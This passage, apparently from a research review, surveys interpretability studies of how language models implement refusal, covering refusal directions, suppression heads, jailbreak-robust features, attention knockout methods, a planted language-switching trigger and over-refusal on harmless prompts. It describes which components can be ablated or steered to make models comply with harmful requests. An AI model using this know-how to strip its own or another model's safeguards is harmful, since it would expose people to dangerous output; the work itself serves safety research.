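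None of these controls replaces the logit lens. Training a separate readout for each layer could do so, and would allow a signal to be counted before it takes the form of output words. The generated answers still help, because whether the model refused doesn't depend on how one reads the intermediate states. They support the claim that late MLPs matter, but don't show exactly how much each layer contributes.

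### Why Frank's estimate for MLPs is lower

In Qwen3-8B, Frank attributes only about 23% of the direct contribution to the refusal score to MLPs. Weng and colleagues find a total gap of 16.7 for MLPs and −1.9 for attention in the same model. The two studies calculate contributions differently, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Frank holds the scale of the final residual stream fixed for every component, while Weng and colleagues rescale the stream after each one. Suppose the stream has 3 units along a refusal direction and a total length of 10, which gives a normalised reading of 0.3. If an MLP then adds something unrelated to refusal that increases the length to 15, the reading falls to 0.2. Weng and colleagues' method would give the MLP a negative contribution, while Frank's would give it zero.

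The prompts also differ, because Frank gave this model political questions while Weng and colleagues used harmful requests. Frank's figure for the MLP share rises from 23% to about 61% on prompts about a single topic, so it varies even within his method.

The studies also differ in which tokens they compare with refusing tokens. Frank uses the first meaningful word of the answer to the matched neutral question, which changes from pair to pair, while Weng and colleagues use a fixed list of agreeable openings. An MLP that affects the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" may have little effect on the choice between "Sorry" and "The".

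To capture indirect effects too, Frank swapped the outputs of whole MLP layers between paired prompts and measured a signal for sensitive content. The strongest layers had roughly two to five times the effect of the layer-17 gate head. But that head is one of 32 in its layer, so this compares a whole MLP layer with a small part of an attention layer.

### The components that build the refusal direction

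Both measures are tied to output words. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) instead asked which components write the refusal direction into the stream. In four chat models, they took the direction from the layer where erasing it most increased harmful compliance, around the middle of the network. They then looked for a small set of earlier components whose outputs could account for that effect.

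The table shows how many whole attention blocks and MLPs were kept, and how much of the original effect remained after erasing the direction from only those components' outputs.

| Model | Attention blocks | MLPs | Share of earlier components | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |

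A value can exceed 100% because it is measured relative to erasing the direction from the stream at one point. Erasing the direction from the components outside these sets did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi-4-mini, but it had some effect in Mistral and more in Qwen. The sets are therefore enough to produce most of the effect, but other components sometimes carry the signal too.

MLPs outnumber attention blocks in every set, but attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The MLPs generally wrote towards refusal on both kinds of request, while several attention blocks did so mainly on harmful ones.

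Refusal can depend on both attention and the MLPs. Suppose the MLPs add 3 along the refusal direction for every request, attention adds 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when the total is above 4. Harmful requests reach 5 and harmless ones reach 3. Attention accounts for the whole difference between them, but the MLPs supply most of the total for harmful requests, and removing either contribution would stop the refusal.

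Siu and colleagues examined only components before the chosen layer, so they left out the late MLPs, which write most of the refusal signal according to Weng and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because attention could supply most of the harmful–harmless difference in the first half of a model, and MLPs could then convert it into a preference for refusing words in the second half. Even in the first half, the selected components account for only 50 to 63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from many smaller contributions.

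### Refusal in models without attention

Some language models have no attention heads. State-space models instead carry information forward in a state that they update at each token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no MLPs either. Removing a single direction raised its harmful compliance rate from 10.5% to 41.5%, so the model has a refusal direction much like those in transformers.

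Bosco and Srinivasan then tested whether Llama-3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba have the same refusal direction in different coordinates. They ran both models on the same requests, found the rotation that best aligned their internal states, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba. Removing the mapped direction raised compliance to 44.0%, compared with 9.0% when they removed a random direction. They conclude that the two models share a representation of refusal.

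That conclusion may be too strong. They define the refusal direction as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and they fitted the rotation on both groups, so a good fit would tend to align that direction. In their favour, a probe transferred by the rotation also worked on categories of harm they had left out of the fit. But the result for Falcon-Mamba's own direction is enough to show that a model can learn to refuse without attention heads.

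Within transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan find that a refusal direction taken from a component's output, before it joins the residual stream, restored refusals under jailbreaks better than one taken from the accumulated stream. In Falcon-Mamba, the stream's direction often produced broken text, which the judge counted as compliance, although the direction worked over a narrow range of strengths. In the transformers they tested, both the attention output and the MLP output gave usable directions.

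## Which heads push a model away from refusing?

An attention head can write against refusal as well as for it. In the chat models that Weng and colleagues measured, attention wrote more against refusal than for it, so whether a model refuses depends on the balance between the two. Suppose some heads write a total of 5 along the refusal direction, others write a total of −2, and the model refuses when the sum is above 2. The sum is 3, so the model refuses. It would stop refusing if the first group's total fell to 4 or the second group's reached −3.

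Llama-2 7B Chat seems to have both heads that promote refusal and heads that work against it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), its harmful compliance rate on one set of prompts was 16.0%. Zeroing three heads that promote continuing the text lowered the rate to 11.2%, zeroing three safety heads raised it to 34.0%, and zeroing random heads left it at 15.6%. Fine-tuning can also shift the balance. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, weakened the heads that contributed most to refusal but largely preserved the contribution of heads that did not support it.

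### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before the answer, and a fixed group of tokens marks where the reasoning ends. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal along this chain with a linear probe. They trained the probe on the last layer's vector at the final token before the answer, using 256 examples of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. The refusal score is the probe's estimated probability of refusal.

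The researchers then applied the probe at every position. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose gradually, levelled off, and fell sharply at the closing tokens of the reasoning. They call this fall the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no fall. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made a model answer immediately, the fall was smaller and the model refused more often.

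Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse while reasoning and that something suppresses the intention at the end. The probe can't fully support this. All its refusal examples involved harmful requests and all its other examples involved harmless ones, so it may have learned to detect harm rather than refusal. Yin and colleagues also trained it only at the last position, which makes its scores in the middle of the reasoning less reliable than the low score at the end.

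Only attention can bring information about the request to the fixed closing tokens, so Yin and colleagues looked for heads that might cause the fall. They took each head's output $o_h$ at the cliff, after the output matrix, and fed it to the probe alone:

$$s_h = w \cdot o_h + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. The researchers call them refusal suppression heads.

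This calculation measures what a head writes at the cliff, but it doesn't show whether the head causes the fall in the refusal score. A head that wrote just as strongly against refusal throughout the reasoning would get the same result, and the refusal score could also fall because heads that support refusal stop writing. The suppression heads might also have a more general function, such as helping the model begin a substantive answer. They would then cause a visible fall only for harmful requests, because the refusal score for harmless ones is already low.

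Ablation gives more direct evidence. Yin and colleagues scaled the heads' outputs to zero and adjusted the remaining output to keep its size stable. Removing 10% of the identified heads more than doubled the refusal score, and removing 3% brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. Yin and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentages of the suppression heads or of all heads. In the 8B Llama model they studied, 3% of all heads would be about 31. They don't describe removing random heads for comparison, so part of the drop in harmful outputs could come from general disruption. They removed only 1% or 3% when generating answers because removing more heads could make the text collapse.

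The researchers also acknowledge that a head's output can mix signals for several tasks, so removing it may damage unrelated abilities, and that later components may compensate for the loss. They left the MLPs largely unexamined, although Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write strongly towards refusal just before the visible answer.

Not all heads that attend to the reasoning markers push a model away from refusing. When reasoning is switched off, some chat formats insert an empty reasoning block before the answer. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), ablating heads that attend strongly to this block lowered a probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did.

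### Using the cliff to choose training data

Because removing heads is impractical in a deployed model, Yin and colleagues propose further safety training on the requests with the largest cliffs. They measure each cliff by subtracting the final refusal score from the score at the plateau. A request whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a cliff of 0.7, so it ranks above one whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.5. They fine-tuned two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) on the top 700 of about 40,000 examples, and compared the results with those from other ways of choosing the data.

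| Training data | Examples | Harmful answers, Llama 8B | Harmful answers, Qwen 7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 40.8% | 43.4% |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
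| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The harmful answers are responses to JailbreakBench prompts, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Training on the 700 examples gave most of the safety gain of training on everything and reduced the models' general ability less. On a second set of prompts, written to get around safety training, both models still gave harmful answers 6% of the time, compared with 1 to 2% after training on everything.

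The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so it's hard to tell how much the cliff score contributes. Small sets can be effective in safety training. Huang and colleagues used only 256 harmful instructions, although they combined them with head dropout.

### Is refusal lost at the start or the end?

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the loss at the other end of the reasoning. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. In the chat models, they identified heads that support refusal, ablated them, and used the resulting change in each layer to define refusal directions. They then measured both models in each pair along those directions.

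While reading a harmful request, the two models gave fairly similar readings. At the first generated token, the chat model's reading stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped. If $G$ is the chat model's reading minus the reasoning model's, the measure of the drop is

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{first token}} - G_{\text{end of prompt}}}{\text{average absolute value of the four readings}}$$

For instance, if the chat model stays at 4 while the reasoning model falls from 3 to 0, the gap grows from 1 to 4. The four readings average 2.75, so $R$ is about 109%. Across 100 harmful requests, $R$ averaged 189% for the Llama 8B pair, 100% for the Qwen 14B pair and 20% for the Qwen 7B pair.

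Part of the drop is probably because a chat model's first token begins its answer, while a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning, usually with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning models opened this way even in most runs that ended in refusal. The Llama-based model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests. So a low reading at the first token doesn't by itself mean that the model will comply.

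The opening still influences the outcome. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", the harmful compliance rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B Qwen-based one. They also trained a single artificial token to go at the start of the reasoning, which lowered the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. With a token trained in the same way for the front of the prompt, the rates were 41.9% and 64.9%. However, the token at the start of the reasoning also raised over-refusal scores, from 5.2 to 11.6 in the Llama-based model and from 13.2 to 37.2 in the Qwen-based one.

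Other evidence points to the start. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several chains of reasoning for each request and several answers for each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome much more consistent in all four models they tested, so the reasoning affects refusal. They then selected requests for which different chains led to different outcomes and regenerated the rest of the text after successive sentences. In the Llama 8B model distilled from R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the outcome was determined more gradually.

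In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a classifier predicted refusal from the model's internal state at the first token, before any visible reasoning. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

The two accounts conflict over whether a model that is going to comply still carries a refusal signal while it reasons. Both teams studied the same two distilled models, but one found that the signal stayed strong until the closing tokens and the other found that it collapsed at the start. The two methods may measure different things. The cliff probe could be detecting that the request is harmful, while the directions from the chat models could be detecting that a refusal is about to begin. Both findings could then hold, because a model can represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning without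 being on course to refuse.

On that reading, the start usually does more to determine the outcome, and the plateau shows recognition of harm more than an intention to refuse. The end can still matter, since cutting the reasoning short increased refusals. Heads at the closing tokens might carry the conclusion of the reasoning into the answer. If so, removing them could change the answer even though the model had already reached that conclusion.

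### Heads that favour an answer letter

Some heads may lower refusal by promoting a different answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of these questions when they were open-ended but almost none when it had to choose a letter.

The researchers ranked heads by how much each directly promoted the letters A, B, C and D, and ablated the top ten. They tested questions that the model usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly when multiple-choice. They used the probability that the first token was "I" as a proxy for refusal. The model began 99.5% of its open-ended refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other open-ended answers.

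| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Probability of "I" | 0.007 to 0.008 | about 0.05 |

The targeted ablation raised the probability of "I" more than sixfold, but by only about 4 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. Without the instruction to reply with a single letter, the probability of "I" was about 0.5, so the targeted ablation recovered less than a tenth of the difference. The correct letter remained far more likely than "I", so a model that always outputs its most likely token would not have begun a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, it was harder to shift the model away from the letter, and the refusal measure stayed near zero.

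Even the small rise may not mean that these heads suppress refusal. Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the letters' scores makes every other token more likely. Suppose the four letters have a total probability of 0.98, "I" has 0.0075 and all other tokens share the rest. Lowering each letter's score by 2 would raise "I" to about 0.05 and reduce a correct letter at 0.77 to about 0.68, even though the score of "I" hadn't changed. Random heads don't control for this because they don't write towards the letters, but comparing the score of "I" with the scores of other non-letter tokens would control for it.

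The ablated heads, in about layers 24 to 31, are also too late to explain the whole effect of the format, because the refusal signal is already weaker by layer 11. At that layer, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.035 for multiple-choice prompts and 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form. The instruction to give only a letter must therefore also affect earlier processing.

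Conversely, a refusal signal can interfere with heads that select an answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came first.

In 93% of cases, the model still appeared to represent which option was correct. But a feature associated with declining and offering an alternative reduced the answer-selecting heads' attention to text marked as harmful, so they often attended to the wrong option. Weakening that feature restored accuracy to 93%.

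### Heads that keep responding when others fall silent

A refusal signal can also weaken in some heads and persist in others. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), by a different team from the one that described the cliff, studied Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct. It compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the models refused, and adversarial versions of the same harmful requests that the models answered. Few adversarial prompts succeeded, leaving 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

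They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the value and output matrices to estimate how each earlier head contributes to it. For each head, they then measured how much its scores overlapped between two kinds of request:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two distributions of scores. Identical distributions give 1 and fully separate ones give 0. The researchers kept heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests, then checked how the adversarial wording changed them.

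| Response to adversarial wording | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20 heads | 21 heads |
| Stronger | 19 heads | 17 heads |
| Little change | 43 heads | 80 heads |

More than 60% of the heads that weakened are in layers 0 to 3, while those that strengthened are mostly in layers 5 to 12. When the researchers pushed the first group's outputs away from refusal, both models answered most of the plain harmful requests they would normally refuse. Doing the same to random heads had a much smaller effect. Disturbing the early heads can therefore be enough to prevent refusal, but Yin, Han and Li note that this doesn't show that successful adversarial prompts always work this way.

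The second group, the heads that strengthened, supplies only part of the signal that remains. Adversarial wording alone reduced the average size of the middle layers' activity along the refusal direction by about 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. Suppressing the second group reduced the remainder by a further 18% and 14%. This measure ignores sign, so it also includes strong activity against refusal.

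It is also unclear whether these heads still respond to the harmful request. The researchers divided each head's score among the words it attended to. The two groups of heads responded similarly to the original harmful words, but the added adversarial text lowered the first group's scores and raised the second's. The second group may therefore be detecting the unusual wording as much as the harm.

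The models' internal activity still helps to identify harmful requests, whatever these heads detect. Yin, Han and Li built a detector from a broader set of components that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed harmful requests and false alarms, averaged 0.888 for Llama-3 and 0.752 for Llama-2 across ten test sets. Classifying a prompt as harmful whenever the model refused it gave averages of 0.797 and 0.664.

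## How is attention to a chosen span reduced, and what does that test?

Most of the experiments so far change a head's output. Researchers can also leave the heads in place and reduce their attention to a token span, a chosen stretch of text such as a system prompt or a single sentence. If the model's behaviour changes, the model may have been using that span. Researchers don't need to know in advance which heads are involved, so the method suits questions such as whether a refusal depends on the system prompt or on the request.

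### The calculation

The researcher makes four choices:

1. The span.
2. The positions that will draw less on it, which might be only the last position or every position after the span.
3. The layers and heads in which the change applies.
4. A factor $a$ between 0 and 1.

At each chosen position, layer and head, the software multiplies the attention weights on the span by $a$, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they sum to one again. If the span originally held a total weight, or mass, of $m$, its new mass is

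$$m' = \frac{a\,m}{a\,m + 1 - m}$$

Adding $\ln a$ to the span's scores before the softmax gives the same result, because $e^{s+\ln a} = a\,e^{s}$. A factor of 0 corresponds to adding minus infinity, which leaves the span with no weight. This full mask is called attention knockout.

In the four-token example, "poison" has a weight of 0.5. With $a = 0.1$, that weight falls to 0.05, while the other weights still total 0.5. Dividing each weight by the new total of 0.55 gives "poison" a final weight of about 0.09.

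| Token | Value | Original weight | Weight with $a = 0.1$ | Weight with a full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| "make" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| "poison" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| end tag | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Head writes | | 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The weight taken from "poison" moves to the other tokens, so the intervention also increases their contributions. Under the full mask, the end tag's contribution doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

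Redistributing the masked token's weight can even produce the whole effect. Suppose the researcher instead masks the start marker, which contributes nothing to the head's output. Its weight of 0.3 goes to the other three tokens, the weight on "poison" rises to 0.71, and the head's output rises from 1.1 to 1.57. If refusal then became stronger, it would be wrong to conclude that the start marker had been carrying a signal against refusal.

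The same factor also affects some heads much more than others. With $a = 0.1$, a span that holds 0.5 of a head's weight falls to 0.09, but one that holds 0.99 falls only to 0.91. A mild reduction therefore barely changes heads that attend almost exclusively to the span. A full mask changes them, but in the 0.99 example it multiplies the weights on all other tokens by 100, which may produce an output unlike any the head normally produces.

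### Where the method comes from

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 and GPT-J each completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to the words naming the subject, in every head across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and repeated this with the window at different depths.

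The probability of the correct word fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle to upper layers. Masking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. So the last position seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. Geva and colleagues note that the test shows where information moves, which may differ from where the model stores it.

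Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, used nearly the same calculation to increase a model's attention to text the user wants to emphasise. Their method, PASTA, multiplies the weights on all the other text by 0.01 and renormalises, which is equivalent to multiplying the weights on the emphasised text by 100. It worked better when applied to selected heads than to all of them. Across four tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 with ordinary prompting and 95.5 with PASTA. When the researchers chose the heads without using data from the task they were testing, the average was 85.9.

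One of their results shows that moving attention can make answers less accurate. They asked GPT-J to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and used PASTA to emphasise the instruction. Valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5% of answers, but correct occupations fell from 25.1% to 18.6%, probably because the extra attention to the instruction left less for the biography, which contained the answer.

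*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied attention suppression to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It masks attention to one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's predictions for later text change. The paper acknowledges that this makes the model process information unlike anything it encountered in training, so some of the change may have little to do with the sentence's content.

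### Deleting text, clearing the cache and ablating a head

Deleting "poison" from the prompt would also stop the head from drawing on it, but the model would then process a different sentence. Every later token would move one position earlier and lose any information it had taken from the word. Attention reduction keeps the text the same and changes only the attention links the researcher chooses.

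Another approach is to edit the cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Removing a span's entries from the cache has the same effect on later tokens as a full mask in every layer and head. Setting the entries to zero has a different effect, because a key of zero produces a score of 0, which softmax converts into a positive weight. In the example, "poison" would keep a weight of 1/6 but its zeroed value would contribute nothing, so the head would write 0.17 instead of the 0.2 it writes under a mask. If the scores of all the other tokens were well below zero, the zeroed word would receive most of the head's attention.

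Reducing attention to a chosen span, usually in many heads at once, tests whether behaviour depends on that span, whereas ablating a head tests whether behaviour depends on that head, whatever text it attends to. Zhou and colleagues made a head's attention uniform, which changes the weights on all positions and so doesn't single out any part of the prompt.

### Information that has already moved

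Masking a word stops the chosen positions from attending to it, but other positions may already have copied its content. Suppose an earlier layer copied information about "poison" to the end tag, raising the end tag's value from 1 to 3. With "poison" fully masked, the head still gives the end tag a weight of 0.2 and writes 0.6. Of that, 0.4 comes from "poison" indirectly, through the end tag.

This kind of leakage matters for refusal. In Llama-2, Arditi and Obeso found that the tag closing the user's message carries a signal about whether the request is harmful. Masking the harmful word only for the last position would leave that signal available.

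An experiment on a planted trigger shows how much the choice of layers matters. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. They zeroed the cached keys and values of those tokens in different ranges of layers. Doing this only in late layers had no effect. As they extended the range back towards layer 17, the preference for French gradually weakened. Whenever the range started at layer 0, the model strongly favoured English, regardless of how many further layers they included.

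By the late layers, then, the model no longer needed to attend to the phrase. Another test supports this, since corrupting the first eight tokens of the phrase from layer 28 onwards had little effect, while corrupting the ninth, which was also the last position in the prompt, removed the French signal. The result for layer 0 is harder to interpret because English is the model's default, so a general disturbance in the first layer could also have stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues don't describe the same test on nine ordinary tokens.

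The effect of masking also depends on which tokens it is applied to and the layer at which it begins. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) masked image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that answers questions about pictures. One task was to count the shapes of a given colour. When the model gave only a number, masking the image at the answer positions caused no observed loss of accuracy. Masking it at the question's tokens lowered accuracy if the mask began before about layer 44 of 64. The question's tokens therefore apparently already contained the image information needed for the answer.

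When the model reasoned step by step, it did need the image while writing. Starting the mask after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two-thirds as much as starting it after one, and starting it after 64 reduced accuracy only a little. By then, the model's own text may have supplied the information. The loss disappeared when the prompt listed each object's colour, shape and location, which supports this explanation. The loss remained when the list left out colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same number of tokens.

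But the text already written doesn't fully determine how much the model still depends on the image. Osaka and colleagues asked a model a follow-up question about a picture and gave it the same first 64 tokens of an answer each time. They varied whether the question's tokens could attend to the image, then masked the image from token 65 onward.

| Could the question attend to the image when the model first wrote the opening? | Could it do so when the researchers replayed the opening? | Accuracy without the later mask | Accuracy with it |
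|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| No | No | 69% | 33% |

For both openings, the later mask caused a larger loss when the question's tokens had no access to the image during the replay. The difference was 8 percentage points for one opening and 20 for the other, although the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from 1 to 15. The words were identical within each comparison, so earlier access to the image must have left something useful in the model's internal states, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

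A researcher can block these internal routes by masking the span for every later position in every layer. The computation at later positions is then almost the same as if the researcher had deleted the span, except that their position numbers don't change. Masking still doesn't remove information that the model restated in its answer before the mask began.

### Sentences that back each other up

Even a well-timed mask may have no effect if the same information appears elsewhere. Dalton (2026) examined this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using addition problems because it is easy to tell which written steps should matter. He compared three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3 7B, produced by supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

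Dalton first used the approach from *Thought Anchors*. He kept a model's written reasoning fixed, masked one span at a time in all layers, and measured how much the predictions changed. A span could be a sentence, a heading or a bullet point. The score for span $i$ is

$$\text{importance}(i) = \max\Big(\max_{j>i} D_{i\to j},\; D_{i\to\text{answer}}\Big)$$

where each $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the predictions with and without the mask, either for a later span $j$ or for the answer. Spans that applied a carry or broke up a number scored higher in the two later versions of the model than in the earliest. Formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low in all three.

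These scores can show that the model's predictions depend on a span, but not that masking it would lead to a wrong answer. They may also be higher for spans near the beginning, because each score is the largest effect on any later span, and early spans have more spans after them.

Dalton therefore let all three models write their own continuations of the final version's reasoning, with the mask still in place. He used only problems that the model solved correctly without a mask, and counted how often the digit in the relevant column changed. Masking a sentence that applied a carry changed this digit about as often as masking a random span.

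Another test makes it less likely that this result means the model was ignoring its written carries. The sentence before the one that applies the carry often computes it, for example by giving a column's total as 12. When Dalton masked both sentences, the final version of the model changed the digit significantly more often than when he masked a random pair. The earliest version also showed a larger effect than with random pairs, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The model evidently doesn't need the sentence that applies the carry if it can recover the carry from the one before.

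Masking both sentences also changed other digits and affected whether the model finished its answer, so the effect is probably not due to the missing carry alone. Still, the comparison with random pairs suggests that these two sentences matter more than most.

### When reducing attention makes things worse

Typing errors often break a word into unusual fragments. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these fragments often receive more attention than their share of the tokens would suggest. To test whether this attention was just a distraction, they reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell, by up to 0.31 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that the model uses the fragments to partly reconstruct the intended words.

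The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the size of the drop suggests. It didn't target the misspelled words directly. Each token $j$ got its own factor,

$$a_j = \sigma(-\lambda s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the distance of the token's internal state from the average, $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.9, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A distance is never negative, so no token keeps more than half its weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token at a distance of 10 keeps less than 1%. The formula in the paper also has no step that makes the weights sum to one again. As written, it would shrink what every head moves, including information from correctly spelled words and numbers. Zhu and colleagues don't describe suppressing an equal number of other tokens for comparison, so much of the drop could be general damage.

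In a more informative experiment, they took 100 problems with typing errors and copied attention scores from a run on the correct text, restored the embeddings of the correct words, or did both. The errors had lowered accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss each change recovered. Negative numbers mean accuracy fell further.

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
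|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Word content | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

The uncertainty is large, especially for Qwen, which had lost only 14 percentage points to begin with. Still, copying the correct attention made three of the four models significantly worse, and restoring both attention and content significantly helped three. Attending to the right place is of little use if the text there is garbled, and the model may need to attend to garbled text differently to get anything useful from it. So a drop in accuracy after attention is reduced doesn't show that the model was using the text as it would use a clean version.

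### What a result can show

If masking a span changes the model's answers, those answers depend on the masked attention links under the conditions of the test. This alone doesn't show that the span's content matters, because masking also moves attention elsewhere and puts the model in an unusual state. The basic control is to mask other spans of the same length in the same prompt, preferably several, at similar distances from the answer. If masking a 20-token instruction changes 30% of answers but masking other 20-token spans changes 25%, most of the effect has little to do with the instruction.

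The length and makeup of the control span matter, as tests on robot models illustrate. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention from the tokens that encode a robot's actions to different parts of the input. In the model π0.5, blocking the image lowered the success rate by 95.9 percentage points, while blocking the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. In OpenVLA, blocking the prompt lowered it by 70.5 points, and blocking a newline token lowered it by 0.4. These results show that blocking attention doesn't always do much harm, but they don't control for length, because a single newline is much shorter than a prompt.

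The text input to π0.5 contains a start marker and a newline as well as the instruction. Blocking all of the text lowered the success rate by an average of about 14 points across four sets of tasks, compared with 1.3 points for blocking the instruction alone. The two added tokens may account for much of the difference, perhaps because heads often place spare attention on such markers. In a test of a system prompt, the markers around the prompt could inflate the measured effect in the same way if the masked span includes them.

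Masking spans of equal length can also disturb a head by different amounts. If one 20-token span receives 0.4 of a head's attention and another receives 0.02, masking the first moves 20 times as much weight. Control spans that receive similar attention would help separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of moving the weight, though a prompt may not contain a suitable span.

Replacing the content gives more direct evidence. Osaka and colleagues swapped the image's cached keys and values for those of a recoloured image with a different correct count. When they did this before the model had written down the colours it needed, its answers shifted towards the new count, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause. They observed no such shift once the model had written enough about the colours.

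If masking a span doesn't change the result, the model doesn't need that direct route, at least on average and by the measure used. Osaka and colleagues caution that individual responses may still change in opposite directions. For example, if five refusals become answers and five answers become refusals, the refusal rate stays the same. A mask may also have no effect because it starts too late, or because another part of the text contains the same information.

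Masking the span at every layer for all later positions, starting before the model begins its answer, rules out leakage. If the model then gives the same answers, those answers don't depend on that span. They may still depend on the information in it, which another sentence could supply, as Dalton's paired masks suggest. To test this, a researcher would have to mask both sentences together and compare the result with masking other pairs of the same total length.

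## Which parts of the prompt does refusal depend on?

Refusal might depend on the words that make a request sound harmful, on the template tokens after the user's message, or on the system prompt. Researchers could test this directly by reducing attention to each span and counting refusals, but few have done so. Most of the evidence comes from adding or deleting text, or from changing what the model has stored at particular positions.

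### Harmful words

A single word can make a model refuse a harmless request. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and marked the words likely to cause refusal. One example is a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Llama-3.3 fully or partly refused 5.4% of the prompts, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 21.1%.

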